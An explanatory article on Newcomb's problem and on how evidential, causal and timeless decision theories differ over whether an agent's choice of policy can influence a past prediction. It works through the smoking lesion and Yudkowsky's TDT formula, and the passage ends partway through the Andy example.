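# Timeless decision theory and whether agents can influence outcomes through the policy they implement

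## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice that appeared around 2010. Both tell an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in the model that somebody else uses to predict her. This makes no difference in everyday choices, but it matters when somebody has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast before she chooses. TDT and UDT then tell her to treat the forecast as depending on her decision, even though it was made earlier. Critics consider this a plain mistake about time and cause. The two sides argue mostly over Newcomb's problem, a case involving two boxes that predates the current state of the debate by about fifty years.

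### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a being called the Predictor predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, left that box empty if it expected her to two-box, and then went away. The player knows all of this, and she knows that the Predictor has an excellent record.

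The Predictor's accuracy varies between versions of the problem. Nozick's Predictor is almost certainly right. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) has the player watch a thousand earlier games in which the Predictor is always right, while Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a Predictor with a 99% success rate. Nozick also added a footnote to stop players from evading prediction by flipping a coin: if the Predictor expects the player to choose at random, it leaves the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky drops this rule because it makes the payoff depend on how the player decides as well as on what she decides. He assumes instead that the player has no coin, or that the Predictor can also predict coin flips.

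| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the cells where the Predictor was right, one-boxers leave with a million and two-boxers leave with a thousand. Within either column, however, two-boxing yields a thousand more. People tend to find one of these observations decisive and the other silly, but they disagree about which. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

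### Evidential decision theory

Under both standard theories, an agent multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome of an option by the outcome's probability given that option, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theories differ on what "given that option" means. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from a website of explanatory articles, calls this the central question of decision theory.

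Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads them as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome would be if she learned, as a piece of news, that she had performed the act, and she picks the act that would be the best news. Writing *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome, *P* for probability and *U* for utility:

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

In the 99% Predictor case, we can use dollars as the measure of utility. Given that the player one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here by mistake; they give $990,000 for the same gamble a little later.) Given that she two-boxes, the box is full with probability only 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A player who follows EDT therefore one-boxes.

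The answer would be the same with a far less accurate Predictor. If the Predictor's accuracy is *q*, one-boxing has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000. The two are equal at *q* = 0.5005, so the Predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The formula does require a player who thinks both acts are possible. If she is certain that she will two-box, the probability of a full box given that she one-boxes is undefined, because it conditions on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such a player two-boxes.

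EDT gets the million, but people wanted another theory because of a family of medical and political examples in which choosing the act that would be the best news looks foolish. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene called CGTA makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum, while the gum protects the throat. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who abstain. Among everybody else, the rates are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore lowers the risk of death in both groups. Yet a decision to chew is evidence of carrying the gene, and by the formula above that evidence can easily outweigh the benefit, so a follower of EDT abstains. She gives up the gum's protection to avoid evidence that she carries the gene, even though abstaining has no effect on whether she does.

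Some philosophers defend EDT here. Ellery Eells argued that the carrier would notice her own craving for gum, and that the craving would already be evidence of the gene, so chewing the gum would give her no further evidence. This is the "tickle defence". But Eells also concluded that an agent who reasons this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which undermines the EDT case for one-boxing.

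### Intervention and causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) grew out of the idea that an agent should ask what her act would cause. English uses different conditionals for what did happen and what would have happened, as in a standard pair of examples given by Arbital. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is surely true, since Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stranger claim, and believing it requires something like a second gunman in waiting. To assess the second claim, one imagines the world exactly as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision but nothing earlier, and works out what would have followed.

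The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this exercise into a mathematical operation. He draws a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the example that Yudkowsky borrows from him, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The diagram breaks the probability of any complete state of affairs into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

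$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise her estimate that it has rained, but someone who empties a bucket over the pavement should not. Emptying the bucket is an *intervention*, which sets a variable by hand and cuts its links to its own causes. In the diagram, this means erasing the arrows that lead into "wet", and in the formula it means deleting the fourth factor and substituting the chosen value. The intervention changes slipperiness but leaves the probabilities of rain, sprinkler and season unchanged. Pearl writes *do*(wet) for this operation to distinguish it from observing that the pavement is wet.

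CDT is the recipe of expected utility with an intervention in place of a piece of news:

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid do(a))\,U(o)$$

Many philosophers use a different notation and write the probability that *o* would follow if the agent did *a*. For the boxes it makes no difference, provided that the forecast counts as causally independent of the act. The diagram for Newcomb's problem is small enough to draw in words:

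```
player's frame of mind → forecast → opaque box → payoff
player's frame of mind → act → payoff
```

The player's frame of mind beforehand causes both the forecast and the act, which is why the two match so well. When she intervenes on the act, she cuts the arrow from her frame of mind to the act. The act still affects the payoff, but no path leads from it to the forecast or to the contents of the opaque box, so she must use the probability she already gave to a full box, *p*, for both options. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

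| | EDT | CDT, if *p* = 0.99 | CDT, if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The EDT column takes its top entry from one CDT column and its bottom entry from the other. The arithmetic is correct on both theories, which differ only over whether the player may use a different *p* for each option. A follower of CDT may well know how she reasons and how accurate the Predictor is. If so, she expects *p* to be near 0.01 and expects to leave with little more than $1,000. She still two-boxes because, on her view, choosing differently could not get her the million.

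CDT also recommends chewing the gum, which is the answer most people want. It treats chewing as an intervention, which cuts the causal arrow from the gene to chewing. The probability of carrying the gene is then the same under both options, so chewing has the higher expected utility.

### The dominance argument

The dominance principle gives an argument for two-boxing that uses no probabilities. It says that if an agent prefers option A to option B whether or not some condition holds, and her choice cannot causally affect whether it holds, she should choose A. In Newcomb's problem, the condition is that the opaque box contains the million. If it does, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. The Predictor has left, so the choice cannot affect the contents, and by the dominance principle the player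 should take both boxes.

Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion but gives a forceful version of the argument for taking both boxes. He imagines that the opaque box has no back and that a friend of the player stands behind it, unable to signal. The friend sees either a million dollars or an empty box. Either way, she knows that the player would leave with $1,000 more by taking both.

The principle needs the clause about causal influence. Without it, a student could reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would rather have spent the week at the beach, and that she should therefore not study. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes. Causal decision theorists hold that the principle requires no independence beyond a lack of causal influence. One-boxers have to deny this or deny that the principle applies, and some of their replies deserve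 careful consideration.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, though without much confidence that he had settled the matter. Almost everybody follows dominance in cases like the gum, so he asked one-boxers what difference would justify following it there and abandoning it in Newcomb's problem. This question shaped much of the later work, and most two-boxers answer that there is no such difference. Nozick also warned his fellow two-boxers against dismissing the problem too quickly, because if one case is clear and the other is not, something must explain why, even if nobody can yet say what.

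### Acts, algorithms, computations and policies

TDT and UDT rest on the claim that the standard theories describe what an agent chooses too coarsely. An *act* is a physical event, such as a hand closing on one box, and a follower of CDT intervenes on the act. The everyday word "algorithm", applied to the reasoning that produced the act, covers two things that need separate names.

Yudkowsky uses multiplication to distinguish algorithms from computations. "Multiply by X" is an *algorithm*, a procedure whose output can vary with its input. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives the *computation* 678 × 987, which has one output, 669,186, on every calculator that works properly. Somebody who has not done the multiplication can still be unsure whether the answer is 669,186 or 669,168, and could sensibly bet on it. Using one word for both invites paradox, because only an algorithm can return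 different answers when given different inputs.

A person's way of deciding resembles a function such as "multiply by X". It takes her situation, beliefs and aims as inputs and returns an act. Once these are specified for a particular player facing the two boxes, the computation has a single output, even if nobody has worked it out yet. When the computation finishes, her body performs the act. The Predictor's forecast may also depend on the output of that computation, if the Predictor modelled her reasoning closely enough.

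A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the ordinary problem, the player sees nothing informative before she chooses, so her policy amounts to a single act. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a variant in which both boxes are clear. The player sees whether the second box is full or empty, and she has two possible acts in each case, so she has four possible policies. One of them is "take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty". She will carry out only half of this policy, but the other half can still matter, because the Predictor fills the second box if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. An empty second box is therefore the result of a prediction about what she would have done if it had been full.

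Policies also differ from algorithms. Long multiplication and repeated addition are different algorithms that give the same answer to every multiplication problem. Similarly, two people who reason quite differently may have the same policy.

### What the dispute is about, and where it came from

All sides agree that the player's choice does not make the million appear or vanish. They also agree about the neighbouring cases. If the Predictor filled the box after watching her choose, she should one-box. If she could bind herself before the Predictor made its forecast, she should bind herself to one-boxing, and a follower of CDT would do so because the binding would cause the forecast. They disagree about a player who comes to the boxes unbound after the forecast has been made. She asks what would happen if she one-boxed, and she has to decide which facts to hold fixed. A follower of CDT holds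 fixed everything that her act does not cause, including the forecast. A follower of EDT asks only what the act would indicate. A follower of TDT or UDT asks what would happen if her computation had a certain output, or if she had a certain policy, and lets the forecast vary along with it. Arbital states the principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm", and the dispute about influence is over the words "as if". One side holds that a rational agent should count the way a past forecast depends on her present computation among the consequences of her choice. The other holds that this dependence is a correlation over which she has no power, however reliable it is.

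Nozick's 1969 essay set expected utility against dominance, and he returned to the puzzle in 1974 and 1993, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished causal from evidential expected utility and defended two-boxing. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He thought that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer, and so should cooperate even in a single round. Drescher argued for one-boxing in a deterministic universe in *Good and Real* (2006). In 2009 Wei Dai proposed UDT, in which an agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, before conditioning on what it observes. Yudkowsky's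 TDT followed in 2010. He offered it as a formal version of superrationality, and its formula intervenes on the output of a computation instead of on the act. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. They named Dai and Drescher among their forerunners and used the term "subjunctive dependence" (more plainly, logical dependence) for the relation between a forecast and an act that both follow the output of one computation.

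## Working out how the prediction depends on the decider

The Predictor's record shows how often its forecasts match people's choices, but not why. CDT recommends taking two boxes whatever the reason, and EDT uses only the strength of the correlation. The reason matters in TDT and its relatives because they treat the forecast as varying with the player's decision only where the forecast depends on the output of her reasoning. The player or her adviser should therefore ask what connects the forecast to the choice before calculating anything.

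### Four possible links

The prediction depends most directly on the decider when the predictor runs a copy of him. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Andy whose mind runs on a computer, so that an experimenter can duplicate it exactly. At 7 a.m. she copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy, and tells it in a recording that she has already filled the box or left it empty, which isn't true yet when the copy hears it. If the copy takes only the opaque box, she puts the million in. The original Andy hears the same recording and chooses at 8 a.m. By then his choice has no causal effect on the box, as in the standard story, but he can't choose differently from the copy unless the hardware fails.

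A Predictor doesn't have to simulate all of Andy, though. When a teacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw at once that they form fifty pairs that each make 101, so he knew the answer was 5050 without doing the slower calculation. A commenter under *The Smoking Lesion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a program that finds the first 10,000 primes, adds one to a counter for each, and stops. You can prove that the counter will end at 10,000 without finding a single prime. Another commenter replied that such a proof is itself a simulation of the only part that matters. It makes little difference to the player which of them is right. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as her own reasoning, it would be a contradiction for her to take one box while the shortcut returns "two".

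A shortcut can also give an estimate. Suppose Andy sits in a room with green walls, and the Predictor runs a million Andys in rooms of every other colour. If 999 in 1,000 of them take one box, the Predictor can be about 99.9% confident that the Andy in the green room will too, because wall colour gives him no reason to choose either way. Mathematicians rely on similar tests. The Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers sometimes passes a number that isn't prime, but each independent run does so with a probability of at most 1/4, so the chance that ten runs all make this mistake is less than one in a million.

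A simpler Predictor might base its forecast on a trait, such as what the player once wrote online about Newcomb's problem, and it might do fairly well. The forecast then depends on the trait, and her present reasoning matters only if it also shaped the trait. Somebody who argued publicly for one-boxing for years and then takes both boxes would leave with $1,001,000. This causes trouble for the theory because no sharp line separates a long list of traits from a rough model of a person's reasoning.

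*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes a case near that line. A subject has just swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows her a clear box containing $10 and an opaque box containing $1,000 or nothing, and tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, with the same pill and the same information. If she took only the opaque box yesterday, it contains $1,000 today. The blogger uses the case to argue that Newcomb's problem needn't be far-fetched, since it only requires a subject who believes the story, and he thinks many people would give it a credence above 0.8. The case is hard to classify. The experimenter only looks up a record, which resembles reading a trait, but the record is of the same person reasoning from the same information, so yesterday's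 session was close to running a copy of her.

The last possibility is that a single cause, such as a gene, produces both the act and the outcome. The two match only because they share that cause, and nobody forecasts anything.

### The two calculators

Copies and reliable shortcuts create logical dependence, which Yudkowsky explains with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to display the result of 678 × 987, too close together in time for a signal to pass between them. Someone who has checked both machines transistor by transistor knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and thinks the two equally likely.

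Her attitude to four bets shows what she believes about the displays:

| The bet pays | Worth, if the displays were independent | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669,168 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if both of these happen | $25 | $0 |
| $2.10 if at least one of them happens | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

She would pay $1 for either of the first two bets. She wouldn't pay even 10 cents for the $100 bet, because it wins only if the two machines disagree about a multiplication. She would pay $2 for the last bet, which is certain to win.

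Suppose an experimenter rolls a die, writes the result on two slips, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A colleague at each place rolls a fresh die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two totals are correlated as long as nobody knows that number. Once an observer reads it, learning the total in Mongolia no longer helps her predict the total on Neptune. This isn't true of two calculators set to the same calculation. Even if she knows everything about the physical state of both machines, seeing the display in Mongolia would still help her predict the display on Neptune, because she doesn't know the result of the arithmetic.

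A causal diagram that shows only the machines' shared history, such as the factory that built them, therefore leads to bad bets. Once she has inspected the machines, it treats the displays as independent. Yudkowsky adds a node for the answer itself:

```
factory → machine in Mongolia → display in Mongolia
factory → machine on Neptune → display on Neptune
answer to 678 × 987 → display in Mongolia
answer to 678 × 987 → display on Neptune
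```

The extra node represents someone's uncertainty about a computation. It belongs in the diagram because that uncertainty behaves like uncertainty about a cause. A person who immediately saw every consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need the node. He warns against reading the arrows to mean that a number physically makes screens light up.

Andy and his copy fit the same diagram, with "what Andy's reasoning returns" in place of the product. An onlooker could scan Andy completely at 7 a.m. and still not know what he will do, but she would know once she saw the copy take one box. The dependence also holds when some error is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that somebody who sees one calculator show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that a second one will too, even though either might malfunction. For a Predictor that only estimates, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation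 to the forecast, arguing that a change in how Andy reasons would change the Predictor's model of him, while a change in the model would not change Andy. He calls this solution somewhat ad hoc and admits that causal networks are not an obvious tool for uncertainty about mathematics.

Causal decision theorists can accept that an onlooker should believe all of this. Yudkowsky's example is Bob, a follower of CDT who has watched a thousand games. When the next player takes only the opaque box, Bob rightly expects it to hold a million. The disagreement starts when Bob becomes the player, cuts the causal arrows into his own act, and stops treating the prediction as correlated with that act. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case, and Bob can answer that he is now the one intervening.

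### Why giving up gum doesn't help

In the chewing-gum case, no one runs or models the decider's reasoning. Yudkowsky begins with a study in which 90% of chewers die of throat abscesses before they are fifty, against 10% of abstainers. A second study then separates the deaths by whether people carry the CGTA gene:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
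| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

(The two studies don't quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but nothing depends on this.)

The gum can protect everybody and still be associated with a higher death rate. Suppose that half the population carries the gene, and that 90% of carriers chew but only 10% of non-carriers do. Then 90% of chewers are carriers, so the death rate among chewers is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 81%. Among abstainers it is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 20%. Learning that she will chew is therefore bad news for a person, because it means she probably carries the gene. But abstaining wouldn't change whether she carries it. If the whole population gave up gum, half would still be carriers, and the overall death rate would rise from about 50% to 55%. If everybody chewed, it would fall to 48.5%.

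The statistics also depend on how the people studied make decisions. In a population of CDT followers, everyone who read the research would chew gum, so chewing would no longer be evidence that a reader carried the gene. For the correlation to hold among people who know about it, carriers have to reason differently from everyone else. Yudkowsky constructs a world in which people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while the gene causes its carriers to decide in a different way that leads them to chew.

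In this world, one carrier's decision depends logically on another's, but there is no such dependence between a carrier's decision and her gene. The gene affects which computation she runs but not what that computation returns, and no result would remove the gene. If the carriers' shared reasoning had led them all to avoid gum, more of them would have died, and abstaining would no longer have been a good sign.

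### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of case using cigarettes, but Yudkowsky chose gum because smoking does cause cancer, and people tend to let what they know about the world override the terms of a puzzle. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance, and smoking itself does no harm. The decider values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't tell whether she has the lesion. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, since something her act can't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. CDT recommends smoking, while EDT, at least at first sight, recommends refraining.

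According to Eells's tickle defence, a smoker already has the bad news from her own craving. This assumes that the gene or lesion works by causing a desire, and that the smoker can detect that desire. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* tests both assumptions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Ahmed, who endorses the defence, replies that the person's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The blogger agrees with Ahmed.

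He is much less happy with the assumption about introspection. Decision theory requires a person to choose whatever is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do this reliably while knowing very little about them. Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desire while deliberating, by noticing herself leaning towards smoking. But while she is merely leaning, the news that she will smoke is still bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and EDT no longer assigns any value to refraining. In Eells's more elaborate version, she treats each tentative decision as evidence and reconsiders until her decision stops changing, but Yudkowsky notes that nothing guarantees it ever will.

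Ahmed also has an argument that needs less introspection. Somebody who refrains because smoking would be bad news learns only that she acts on such considerations, which is no evidence about her genes. The blogger answers with a case he calls "Smoking Lesion 2", in which the gene causes a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. All carriers smoke, and it is rational for them to do so. The decider doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this, and she can't read her own desires well enough to find out. If she refrains, she can be nearly sure that she is safe, so EDT recommends refraining. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because she doesn't know how much she wants to smoke and so doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news on balance. The blogger isn't certain that the story is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence covers many medical cases but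 not all.

How we classify a case depends little on whether the tickle defence succeeds. The defence is about whether EDT gives bad advice, and either way the lesion was there before the smoker started thinking and would have been there whatever she concluded.

### What separates the cases

Nozick asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the gum, and Gibbard and Harper thought that it didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a Predictor, unlike a lesion, contains an accurate representation of the player's reasoning. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion* says that the Predictor detects a disposition to two-box and responds to it, whereas a disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and only happens to accompany the cancer. Another objects that by the time the player chooses, her earlier disposition is as fixed as any lesion. She can't now cause that disposition to have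 been different, but this doesn't show that the prediction and the lesion came about in the same way.

A variant in the same thread separates the two ideas. The Predictor first decides whether to give the player the million, then puts a device in the box that subtly influences her brain so that she takes one box if the money is there and both if it isn't. To her it feels like ordinary deliberation. The contents and her choice could match perfectly even though the contents don't depend on how she reasons, because the device makes her choice depend on the contents. The commenter who invented the device considers this case equivalent to the smoking lesion, which seems right. He thinks the player should take one box and, by the same logic, that people in the smoking lesion case shouldn't smoke. Another forum post, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, also defends the evidential answer in medical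 cases generally, with the help of a thought experiment called Coin Flip Creation.

A common cause can produce an outcome through the decider's reasoning, or a model of it, or by a route that bypasses her reasoning, so the label "common cause" alone doesn't settle whether the outcome depends on the decider. Andy's state at 7 a.m. is a common cause of his copy's choice and his own. Viger, Hoefer and Viger even argue for one-boxing from a common-cause structure. They hold that a rational person's mental states cohere over time, and that a decision is an extended process, like a golf swing that needs its follow-through after the ball has gone.

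Yudkowsky offers a test that requires no agreement about any of this, which is whether the decider would benefit from making an unbreakable resolution well in advance. In Newcomb's problem, she would benefit from resolving to take one box, even by CDT's standards. In the gum case, resolving to abstain would only deprive her of the gum's protection. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who is offered both kinds of commitment. She eagerly commits to taking one box but refuses to commit to not smoking, even if the commitment would take effect before the cancer spread. A CDT agent that could redesign its own way of deciding would make the same distinction. The two problems therefore differ by CDT's own standards, which Gibbard and Harper did not concede.

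EDT can also fail the test. In a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, subjects drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. The chocolate soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it receives a million dollars after the study. The vanilla soda causes a desire for vanilla and brings no prize, but anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of subjects ate the flavour that matched their soda. When choosing an ice cream after drinking, a follower of EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she had to commit to a flavour before drinking, she would value chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000, so she would choose vanilla.

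Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't seen them before. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, one after changing their mind. He acknowledges that the sample is small. Still, their answers don't fit Nozick's later suggestion that people mix causal and evidential reasoning and follow whichever has more at stake, because the stakes in the two problems are the same.

With a Predictor that reads traits, the result of the test depends on which traits it reads. If it studies people's faces for signs of resolve, the decider benefits from sincerely resolving to one-box. If it goes by old forum posts, her resolution has no effect unless she also posts about it, and the benefit then comes from the post.

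### Whether the test settles the later choice

Causal decision theorists have a good reply to a player who arrives after the forecast, never made any resolution, and might hope to use the test to decide what to do. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected his preferences to change. A follower of CDT who binds herself to taking one box does so to influence the Predictor, not because she expects her preferences to change, since she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout.

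Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. The first player can trust the second or play safe, and the second does better by exploiting the first whatever the first does. The first player expects this and plays safe, so both receive 2. If the second could visibly commit herself not to exploit, the first would trust her, and they would receive 4 and 3. The second player would therefore give up some of her payoff to make such a commitment. This is consistent with her preferring to exploit later, because an early commitment has different effects from a late choice.

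Yudkowsky answers that resolving in advance to take one box and choosing it spontaneously have the same results. The Predictor forecasts both kinds of one-boxer equally well, and both receive the million. He thinks a theory is defective if its followers must commit in advance to get what others get by just choosing. He adds that the follower of EDT in the soda experiment could also protest that her early and late decisions differ, because they differ as news. Anyone who dismisses that protest because the payoffs are identical should also dismiss the causal decision theorist's protest. But this argument assumes that outcomes are the right measure, which is what the two sides disagree about, and Yudkowsky says he hasn't yet made the case for it. At this stage he claims only that the two problems have different structures.

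Ahmed makes a related objection to CDT. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports that the simplest argument for taking two boxes relies on the principle that nobody should choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and he presents puzzles in which CDT appears to violate such principles. This is a serious objection to CDT as a guide to planning, but it doesn't settle how many boxes a player should take when she has one choice left and no earlier choices to make it consistent with.

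### A checklist for new cases

The decider or her adviser can ask the following, roughly in this order.

1. Does anybody run, or reason about, the decider's own reasoning on this question? A twin who faces the same choice counts, even if she forecasts nothing. If nobody does, treat the case like the gum.
2. If somebody made a forecast, what did she base it on? If it was a trait, would the trait have been different had the decider's reasoning gone the other way?
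3. Imagine a complete inspection of whatever led to both the outcome and the choice, such as the gene or Andy's state at 7 a.m. If that would remove the correlation, there is no logical dependence. If the correlation would remain until somebody worked out the decision, there is.
4. Do the statistics come from people who knew what the decider knows, and who reasoned as she does? If not, they may not apply to her.
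5. Would an unbreakable resolution, made before the forecast, have improved her prospects? If so, check that the conclusion itself would have done the work, and not some side effect such as a public announcement.
6. If more than one link is still possible, how likely is each? She will need these probabilities when she calculates.

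## Choosing an output with timeless decision theory

Once a player knows how the forecast depends on her reasoning, she can use TDT to calculate what to do. Much as in CDT, she draws a causal diagram, sets the value of one node directly, and works out what follows. Under TDT, she sets the output of the computation that leads to her act, whereas under CDT she would set the act itself.

### The procedure

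1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation, including whatever led to the forecast.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that the decider is now carrying out.
3. Draw arrows from that node to her own act and to every other place where somebody runs the computation or predicts it.
4. Fill in what she knows about the starting state of her reasoning, such as her beliefs, her aims and the choice in front of her.
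5. Set the new node to one possible output and recompute everything downstream of it.
6. Calculate the expected utility, then do the same for each of the other outputs.
7. Return the output with the highest expected utility, and act on it.

Nobody can observe the node in step 2 directly. People learn its value only by watching something run the computation, just as they might learn the product of two numbers from a calculator.

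Pearl's diagrams normally leave out the causes of the experimenter's own decisions. Yudkowsky includes them, because decisions do have causes and ignoring them can spoil an experiment. Suppose somebody wants to check that wetting the pavement has no effect on the rain. If she picks the days herself, she may keep putting off the test until the rain stops, and then wet pavements will seem to bring dry weather. Flipping a coin each morning avoids this problem, but to see why, she has to think of her own choices as having causes. A timeless diagram only extends this reasoning to the decision she is making now.

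Step 4 works much like Eells's tickle defence, since a smoker who fills in her own craving learns nothing more from her decision to smoke. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a forum post, Yudkowsky says that an agent who can't observe its own utility function falls outside the theory as he formulated it. This is a limitation, since doubts about introspection were also the main problem with the tickle defence. He also connects the step with free will, saying that a person's education and upbringing determine who is making the decision, but the decision is still up to her.

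Steps 1 and 3 require the most judgement. A philosopher's puzzle supplies the diagram, but in real life somebody has to draw it, and TDT includes no general method for doing so. Yudkowsky's 2009 forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists several cases that he couldn't yet handle, including computations that depend on other computations, resemble them to an uncertain degree, or reason about them without simulating them. He adds that classical CDT offers even less here, because it takes as given what would follow from each act.

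### The formula

The same post condenses the procedure into one line:

$$\underset{A\,\in\,\text{Actions}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{O\,\in\,\text{Outcomes}} \text{Utility}(O)\; P(\text{this computation yields } A \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow O \mid \text{rest of universe})$$

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| argmax over *A* | Return the action for which the sum is largest |
| Sum of Utility(*O*) × *P* | Expected utility, as in EDT and CDT |
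| "this computation yields *A*" | The computation now evaluating the formula returns *A* |
| □→ | "If this were so, that would follow", worked out by setting the node and recomputing its descendants |
| "rest of universe" | The other known facts, above all the starting state of the computation |

The last part of the formula, "rest of universe", does not include the contents of the opaque box. If it did, a player would have to hold them fixed while comparing the two outputs, and the formula would recommend taking both boxes. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives a more careful rule, under which the agent revises nothing upstream of the output but recomputes everything downstream of it, even facts she already knows.

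The words "this computation" make the formula refer to itself. Yudkowsky calls this a Gödelian diagonal, after the logician Kurt Gödel's method for constructing mathematical sentences that refer to themselves. The self-reference seems to lead to an endless loop, because the agent can't find the output without evaluating the formula, and the formula contains the output. The agent avoids the loop by setting the node by hand, which lets it suppose that the computation returns *A* without first working out what it actually returns.

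The cut also prevents a mistake that Drescher described. For example, an agent might choose among several numbered actions, each worth its own number. It works out that action 7 is worth 7, and then considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picked action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is sound given what the agent knows about itself, but action 6 is only worth 6. An agent that follows TDT avoids this mistake because, when it supposes that the computation returned a particular output, it draws no conclusions about why.

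### Andy at 7 a.m. and at 8 a.m.

Andy, the man whose mind runs on a computer, is the clearest case to work through. The experimenter fills or empties the opaque box according to what his 7 a.m. copy does, and he chooses at 8 a.m. Yudkowsky draws three Andys besides the one who arrives at 7 a.m., and the diagram comes out like this:

```
Andy at 7 a.m. → simulated Andy → opaque box → payoff
Andy at 7 a.m. → Andy at 8 a.m. → payoff
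abstract Andy → simulated Andy
abstract Andy → Andy at 8 a.m.
```

The "Abstract Andy" node represents the output of Andy's reasoning, given the recording he hears and the choice he faces. It has the same role as the product in the example of the two calculators. Yudkowsky labels the node "Platonic", though he says he isn't making any claim about whether computations exist in a realm of their own.

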